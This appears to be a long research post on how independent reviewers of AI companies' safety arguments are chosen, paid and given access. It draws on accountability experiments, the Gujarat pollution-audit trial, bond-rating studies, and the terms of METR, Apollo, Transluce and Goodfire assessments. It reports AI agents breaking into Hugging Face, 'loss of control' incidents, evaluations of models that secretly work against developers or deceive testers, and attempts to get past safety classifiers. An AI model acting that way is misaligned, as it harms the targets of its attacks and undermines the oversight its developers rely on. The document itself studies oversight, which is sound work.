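Other reviewers have had time but no private access. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) used public evidence to examine Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic already treats that model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with a basic technical background, so the open question was whether it could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test of this dated from May 2026. They urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more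 evaluations that involve people, and have others assess the risk independently. Outsiders can tell from public documents that a company's tests are getting old, but they can't tell whether its safeguards are switched on.

Private access doesn't help with parts of the argument that the reviewer isn't asked to examine. METR reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and notes that it did not look at the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. During METR's review in March and April, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms. METR might have missed this even if it had reviewed those sections, but it would have had a reason to ask where the classifiers were running, and a simple question had already worked once.

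A reviewer can get around this by writing its own assessment instead of reviewing the company's. METR tried this with *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Somebody other than the company's management could also decide when the company's reports need external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one for the August 2026 Risk Report, which disclosed the gap in the classifiers, but thezvi notes that it had not done so.

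## How accountability, pay and appointment change criticism

METR's reviews don't show how METR would have behaved if someone other than Anthropic had chosen it, or what Anthropic's staff would have written for a different reader. Finding out requires changing those conditions, as psychologists and economists have done in experiments with students, accountants and pollution auditors. In 1974, an American bond-rating agency also changed who paid it.

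### Expecting to be questioned

In this research, people are accountable if they expect to justify their views to someone. Early experiments seemed to contradict one another. Some accountable people said what their audience wanted to hear, some thought harder, and some held more firmly to their existing views. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger proposed in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989) that the response depends on whether people know the audience's views and whether they have already taken a position.

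Researchers randomly divided 325 people into groups and asked for their thoughts on university tuition fees, affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group believed that its answers were anonymous and would go to researchers elsewhere. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant on tape. Some knew nothing about this person, some were told the person was consistently liberal, and some were told the person was consistently conservative. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half marked their opinions first.

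Scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't understand how anyone disagreed got a 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing the innocent got a 3. Higher scores required people to connect the two sides, for instance by saying when each consideration should win. These were the averages:

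| Who would question them | Wrote thoughts before giving an opinion | Wrote thoughts afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting a stranger to question them made people more self-critical if they hadn't yet given an opinion, and less self-critical if they had. Among people who didn't have to defend their opinion, giving one made no clear difference (1.64 against 1.56, which could easily be chance). So people seem to have stopped considering the other side because they were preparing a defence.

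People who knew their audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions moved towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher means more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal audience, 4.37 for a conservative one and 4.80 with no audience. Tetlock and his colleagues had thought this shift might be a reflex, but it disappeared among people who gave their opinions straight away. The researchers concluded that people had tried to imagine how the other person saw the issue and had partly persuaded themselves.

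Even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.05, well below the score of the person who was ambivalent about the death penalty. Complex thinking also isn't necessarily correct. But Tetlock and colleagues cite other experiments in which accountability made people less overconfident and more willing to revise a first impression. They also cite one by Fox and Staw, in which managers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A month before release, someone defending a safety argument to a sceptical reviewer is in a similar position.

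Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research to examine when accountability reduces a bias, has no effect, or makes the bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to justify what they said before.

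### Why habit and organisation are hard to separate

Feynman wanted scientists to criticise themselves, while Mercier and Sperber would leave criticism to other people. The people in Tetlock's experiment criticised themselves because they expected criticism from others. They did this without training and before anyone had raised an objection, so they could evidently already do some self-critique. Whether they did it depended on the conditions the experimenters set.

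Personality predicted much less. Dogmatic people wrote slightly simpler thoughts overall, but they were no more likely than others to justify themselves after giving an opinion. Socially anxious people seemed both more self-critical before committing and more defensive afterwards, though the paper gives one of those correlations the wrong sign. The experiment didn't measure trained habits, so it can't rule them out. But the results do mean that a company can't judge its authors' habits without considering who reads their work, since a team that looks complacent may just know what its reader wants.

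For the power-grid claim, the company could tell the author on the first day that an expert will question it, then choose the expert by lot once the draft is finished. The author would then have a reason to consider several kinds of objection while the exercises can still be changed. If the company announces that the model is safe before bringing in the same expert, the author may be more stubborn. A reviewer with well-known views causes a different problem. An author who has read METR's earlier reviews can usefully prepare for its usual objections, but may not think of any others.

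The author answers to a boss as well as a reviewer. *Do the Right Thing* tested accountability on employees of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The effects differed considerably from those in the laboratory. Accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information that would be acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. In an AI company, the author might not know what the reviewer thinks but will usually know what the head of the product team thinks, and will still have to work with that person after the review.

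What people are accountable for also matters. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared forecasters who were accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, or both. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy. People who write safety arguments are mostly accountable for their reasoning, but scoring their smaller predictions would make them accountable for accuracy too.

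### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an auditor the factory chooses and pays. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling at a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so presumably some auditors never took the samples.

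Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. They made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
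3. Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a random fifth of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at some of the other factories, so the researchers could see how the old system had been working. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne dust, and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% above the limit.

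Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some cheating probably continued, because auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of dust readings just under the limit, where the engineers found only 14%. Several firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors.

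Pollution from the factories under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group make the average fall look larger, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

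### Which of the four changes worked

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory under the new rules got the first three together and the fourth a year later. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If a central pool pays auditors but factories still choose them, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency. Rechecks have the same weakness if lenient auditors keep winning customers.

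There is tentative evidence about the effects of two of the changes, pay for accuracy and rechecking. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other factories. Pay may have caused the rise, but so could anything else that changed for those auditors at the same time. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their factories, apparently because they realised it could happen again.

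The Gujarat trial doesn't show what changing the payer would do by itself, which limits its use as evidence that AI companies shouldn't pay their own reviewers. A law that created a central pool to pay reviewers but didn't require rechecks of their work might achieve very little.

The rechecks didn't have to be frequent. If an auditor invents the readings at ten factories, and each has a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that engineers visit at least one of them is

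1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An AI company could let an outside team rerun a random fifth of its safety tests. The original testers would need to report their scores before learning which tests had been chosen, or they could take more care with those.

### When the reviewer believes the biased answer

Bazerman and his colleagues worry about auditors who don't know that their reports are false. The Gujarat trial provides little evidence about them, because an auditor who reports samples that nobody took knows the report is false. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 professional auditors on five cases for which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time,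 and the second group 21%.

The companies were fictional, and nobody was paying these auditors to favour anyone. The auditors also had good reasons to be careful, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse. They rejected most of the accounts, yet a line about who had hired them still seems to have made a difference. The evidence isn't very strong (p = .037). When the auditors worked out the right figures for themselves, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

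A second experiment, with 112 people who weren't auditors, tested whether people can set such a bias aside. Some played a buyer or seller of a company, and others played their advisers. The advisers first reported the company's value publicly, which gave them a reason to help their own side. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance. An adviser who had exaggerated on purpose could have earned the bonus by giving a more honest private estimate. But the private estimates were biased in the same direction as the public ones, so Moore and colleagues concluded that the advisers believed their own biased figures.

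A reward larger than three dollars might have made people think harder, but rewarding accuracy helps only if people know, or can work out, which way they are wrong. The Gujarat auditors could improve their accuracy by taking the samples, but the advisers had no such easy step because they already thought they were being fair.

People who review safety arguments are often closer to the advisers. If a reviewer has helped to write the power-grid argument or defended it to a journalist, the company can't rely much on a promise to be objective afterwards, even a sincere one. It should give the job to someone who hasn't argued either side. A role can also bias a reviewer towards finding fault. Barrett's team set out to show that Google DeepMind's model was not safe to deploy, so readers should allow for bias from that role as they would for bias from DeepMind's own.

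### Who pays for a bond rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but the big American agencies began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years the same bond could have a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors.

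Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did until it switched to charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

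The timing of S&P's switch wasn't randomized, so something else at S&P might have changed in 1974. But a general improvement in the economy can't explain the result, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too. The pattern is roughly what Bazerman and his colleagues would predict. The bias, if it was one, was modest, but it could have affected many bond ratings.

Changing who pays for credit ratings doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because investors have interests too. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, would rather the agency didn't downgrade it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises an experiment in which participants who rated companies for investors favoured whatever suited their client's position. This bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice it. A government or insurer that paid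 for reviews of AI safety arguments would have its own preferences too, so it would help to have other experts read the results.

### What a distant reviewer doesn't know

Another explanation for S&P's higher ratings is that it had learned more about the companies it rated. A company that hires an agency can tell it things the public doesn't know, such as its plans and unpublished accounts. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same two switches and found that the agencies paid by issuers then became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those paid by investors. When the agencies paid by issuers were more optimistic, the companies also tended to earn higher profits later.

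Bias and private information could both have raised the ratings. Jiang and colleagues' best evidence for bias is that ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, and a weak borrower is one sign of such a conflict. But private information may also matter most for weak borrowers, because it's harder to tell from their public accounts whether they will survive. The default records make it unlikely that the higher ratings were only favours to customers.

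If so, an independent reviewer pays for independence with knowledge. A simple way to think about this is

share of flaws reported = share the reviewer finds × share of those the reviewer is willing to report

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer who works closely with the developer finds 80% of the serious flaws in an argument but softens or drops half of them, so 40% reach the reader. A distant reviewer finds 40% and reports 90% of those, so only 36% reach the reader, even though this reviewer is much more candid. If rechecks made the close reviewer report 75% of the flaws found, 60% would reach the reader. Distance helps the reader only if it increases the reviewer's candour by a larger factor than it reduces what the reviewer finds.

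In Gujarat, it probably mattered little that a randomly assigned auditor might never have seen the factory before, because anyone with the right equipment can measure the dust in a chimney. A new reviewer of a safety argument is at a greater disadvantage, and could easily miss something like the assumption that Anthropic dropped between its two sabotage reports. Random assignment therefore makes more sense for rerunning tests than for judging a long argument.

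### Which conditions hold in AI

The Gujarat trial depended on a fact that somebody could measure, and some claims in a safety argument can be checked in the same way. An outsider with access can find out what the model scores on the power-grid exercises, whether the testers let it run code, or whether a classifier blocks a test request. But nobody can measure whether the risk of sabotage is "very low", and a catastrophe that doesn't happen is weak evidence that it was never likely. Credit ratings are in between, because one default doesn't show that a good rating was wrong, but an agency's record becomes clear over thousands of bonds. AI companies have published only a few safety arguments and change their models every few months, so there is no comparable record for judging their claims.

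The engineers in Gujarat could also arrive unannounced, and they were backed by a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories at least once in the year before the trial. METR came to Anthropic by invitation and couldn't have stopped a release. More auditors wanted to join the Gujarat scheme than it needed, and the colleges that rechecked them could never compete for the same work. But few people can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, so choosing reviewers by lot might sometimes pick someone who can't do the job, and many of the people who could recheck a reviewer would be competitors or former colleagues.

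The conditions in Tetlock's experiment are easier to reproduce. Without a regulator, a company can keep the reviewer's name secret and tell authors at the start that someone will question them. Making sure that they haven't already committed to a view would be harder, because people who have spent a year building a model usually have an opinion about whether it is safe before anyone asks them to write an argument.

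Moral seduction can also easily affect safety arguments. Rechecks would help most with the parts that depend least on judgement. If an outside team had sent test requests to a random selection of Anthropic's platforms each month, it would probably have found the missing biological-weapons classifiers long before eleven months had passed. The same team could have counted the answers in Anthropic's staff survey and found that one was missing, but it couldn't have checked whether the other 15 employees were right.

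## The terms on which AI companies admit outside assessors

An outside team could have found Anthropic's missing classifiers by sending a few test requests, but only if Anthropic had given it access. AI companies mostly decide which critics get access, how long they keep it and what they may say afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several assessors published many of these terms, so outsiders can now check them against the five parts of independence.

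### Who chooses the reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has rules for choosing who reviews the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to pick reviewers who have experience testing models for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

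The rule about income is looser. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely on" Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, this would allow a reviewer that gets 90% of its income from AI companies.

Anthropic has to consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it chooses an outside reviewer. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer who looks too friendly, but the policy gives it no power to propose a tougher one. The Trust can also demand a review of all or part of any Risk Report.

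Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic must get one only when a report covers a model that Anthropic itself considers "highly capable" and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusion. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that too much is missing. "Highly capable" roughly means that Anthropic's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause.

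People can disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk from July's models was low but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that underestimates its models may also conclude that it doesn't yet need anyone to check the estimate.

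The timing could also weaken the review. Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report before sharing it with the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers get it within a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the report's writers have a position to defend, which in Tetlock's experiment made people less self-critical. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require this.

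Anthropic may also divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, as long as an outside reviewer sees each section. This makes sense for biology and computer security, since few people know both equally well. But if one reviewer checks the power-grid exercises and another checks the classifiers, both may miss that the argument leaves out a platform where the classifiers don't run.

OpenAI chose the four organisations that it admitted in November 2026, and it can also turn down individual assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen the nonprofit's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are good reasons to reject someone, but they could also be a pretext for rejecting a critic. An assessment organisation could make this harder by publishing how many of its staff the company turned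 down.

### Whom the assessor answers to

None of these assessors takes orders from the developer as an employee does, but each needs a way to pursue disputes. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't work, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

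This lets Transluce bypass a manager who wants to suppress a result, much as internal auditors can report to a board. It works only if the committee is willing to overrule the executives, and outsiders may never learn whether it was willing.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has a different relationship with OpenAI. Its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems, though it will also publish some of what it learns. This may make the models safer, but it is closer to hiring a specialist than to admitting a critic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

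### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it relies on donations, including about $17 million announced in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which raises money from philanthropists. From August to October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and used the company's models for free, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

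Transluce isn't taking payment for its work at OpenAI either, though OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and somewhere to sit.

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, accepts no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

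These rules deal with bribery better than with an assessor's hope of being hired again. Suppose an assessor earns $1 million for each assessment and has a 90% chance of another contract after a friendly report, but a 60% chance after a harsh one. Writing the harsh report costs the assessor an average of $300,000 in future income, even though the current contract pays the same whatever the assessor finds. The Gujarat auditors had this problem too, since the factories could hire someone else the next time.

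Assessors that refuse fees still depend on companies to invite them back, and donors may not want to pay indefinitely for checks on companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. A larger system of assessment would probably need another source of money, such as a levy that developers pay and someone else spends.

A developer can also offer to buy the assessor. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if Goodfire never sells, it would find it hard to treat a possible buyer of that size as an ordinary client.

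### Six days on site

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

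The investigators still published a report revealing how large the attack was, so a short visit on the company's terms can be very useful. But they called their investigation "brief", and three people can't check much in six days.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

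A reader of such a summary can't tell whether the company removed a password or the most worrying finding. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These are their main terms:

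| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | An important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Relevant code and data, training results, and unfinished versions of selected models | OpenAI selects the employees it may question |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests may have missed | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
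| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, in what it calls "deep access" | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

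Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This condition is useful and takes little effort to meet. If OpenAI refuses to show how the model did with better hacking tools, for instance, readers will at least know that Transluce asked.

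METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed work is narrower. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities rather than only rerun OpenAI's tests. But the first phase doesn't cover other training runs or how OpenAI's staff use a model after training. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, though they hadn't settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

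Access to employees seems to be the biggest gap. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

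The engineer who remembers that the team dropped the hardest power-grid exercises may not be on the approved list. OpenAI allows assessors to ask to speak to such a person, and Apollo may suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the assessor would have to know whom to ask for. Messages between colleagues or a casual conversation at lunch would be good ways to find out.

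OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also has reason to worry about security, because an assessor who sees how it trains its models could later take that knowledge to a rival. Assessors can also spend more time on narrow questions. Apollo's six people will have four months to test four claims, or up to 24 person-months, while the Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 person-days on site.

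A developer can choose narrow questions that miss its weakest points. thezvi complains that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. It also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's agreements are strongest on alignment. Transluce will stay for six weeks, although it and OpenAI intend to add about eight more in early 2027, with broader access.

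### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

For its 2025 review of the sabotage report, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let Anthropic check the text before publication. Such a check can prevent accidental publication of trade secrets, but if it removes the reasons for a conclusion, readers have to take the assessor's word for it.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessors spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, and held about fifteen interviews, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

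Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, and so increase the risk that worried METR. This is a serious argument, and it's stronger for AI research than for most industries. It also suits Anthropic, and outsiders can't judge how much of the removed material would have helped a competitor.

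METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted METR's report, and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The researchers who studied OpenAI's monitoring that summer did not have this right, which a company can grant without revealing any secrets.

In formal reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the reviewer must say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to its disagreements with the company. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret, including a model's architecture, cost and size, but is otherwise free to publish, even about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Readers who can't see the evidence therefore get a second opinion on whether hiding it was justified, though that opinion would be more convincing from someone who hadn't worked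 on the review.

Under an unusual rule that thezvi quotes from its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about the dropped exercises, Apollo could look for the test plan that included them and publish what the plan showed. If no plan had survived, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

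The rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken or malicious employee. It also means Apollo may learn something important from a person it believes and be unable to tell anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI can request other redactions, though it has agreed not to do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The limit on Transluce worries me more than any of these redaction rules would if I were relying on the public report alone.

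The outside assessor will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that the model deceives its testers, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. Companies often use their newest models internally first, so the public might not learn about a problem until the model is on sale, or might never learn about it if OpenAI doesn't release the model.

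OpenAI also wants time to fix flaws before an assessor publishes them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles the company published in September. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing an unfixed flaw shows attackers where to look. That reason doesn't apply to a bad argument, such as a claim that a model is safe based on a survey that can't support it, because reading about the mistake doesn't help anyone do harm.

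### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access rules help outside assessors less if employees are afraid to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni says he was also involved in investigating the attack.

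The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak says the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

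Wang's case seems to have been about something else. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, she says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies ever dismissing anyone, including the three, for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in a letter they had published, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

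The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak over what he told METR, which he says is the reason it gave him, without objecting to his opinions about safety. The public doesn't know what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs. KJZZ reports that METR declined to comment. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished criticism, enforced a reasonable rule, or did some of both.

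Their former colleagues have to decide what to say to the next assessor without knowing either. The three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made people afraid, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases if it wrote down what employees may tell an assessor and promised not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Approved lists and formal confirmation are such rules, but they mostly protect the company.

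### Critics without an invitation

Some critics, such as university researchers who test public models, don't need an invitation. They may still break the company's terms of use by trying to make a model misbehave.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow agreed rules. They also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to send each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw. A safe harbour would make uninvited critics bolder, but it wouldn't give them access to more information. Someone testing the public model still couldn't find out what happened to the hard power-grid exercises.

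Bounties reverse the usual conflict of interest, because critics are paid only for the flaws they find. But the company decides which flaws count, and it usually pays for ways around a safeguard rather than mistakes in a safety argument.

An unclaimed bounty can also be weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a general method of getting past its classifiers. It reported in 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying without success. The full prize would have come to $5 for each hour the group spent. Skilled attackers can earn far more elsewhere, so a company that cites such a result should say who took part as well as how long they tried.

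Governments can demand evidence that a company would not volunteer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, including messages that the November assessors can't read.

### What the White House accord asks for

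In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

OpenAI committed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and it says its November agreements support that commitment. If they do, an assessment can count as independent even though the company approves the assessors, selects the employees they may question and decides how much they see. An assessor who disagrees can complain in public or leave, but can't make the company do anything.

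Apollo Research set a higher standard in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before OpenAI announced the pilot. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo has since accepted terms that it calls a first step. That is probably sensible, since refusing would have left it with no access, but it shows how little bargaining power an assessor has when the developer can say no.

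A law could change this by giving someone other than the developer the power to appoint assessors and order access. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Its own policy leaves both decisions mostly to Anthropic. If a law merely required every developer to hire an outside auditor, developers would still choose and pay the auditors and control much of the auditors' access.

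## Whether criticism changes decisions about training and release

An assessor who can see and publish everything may still find that nobody acts on the report. Sceptics of red teaming expect this to be the usual outcome.

To show that a criticism changed a decision, we need to know what the company had first decided, what the critic said, and how the decision then changed. Suppose the company had planned to release the model in the power-grid claim on 1 October. On 20 September a reviewer objected that the testers hadn't let the model run code, and the company postponed the release to repeat the exercises. That would meet the standard. If the company had never set a date, we couldn't tell whether the objection delayed the release.

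Something else, such as a shortage of computing power, may still have caused the change. A company can consider an objection carefully and be right to reject it, so an unchanged decision doesn't prove that the review was for show. Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews don't meet the standard, because they changed the company's reports on models that people were already using.

### The update that felt slightly off

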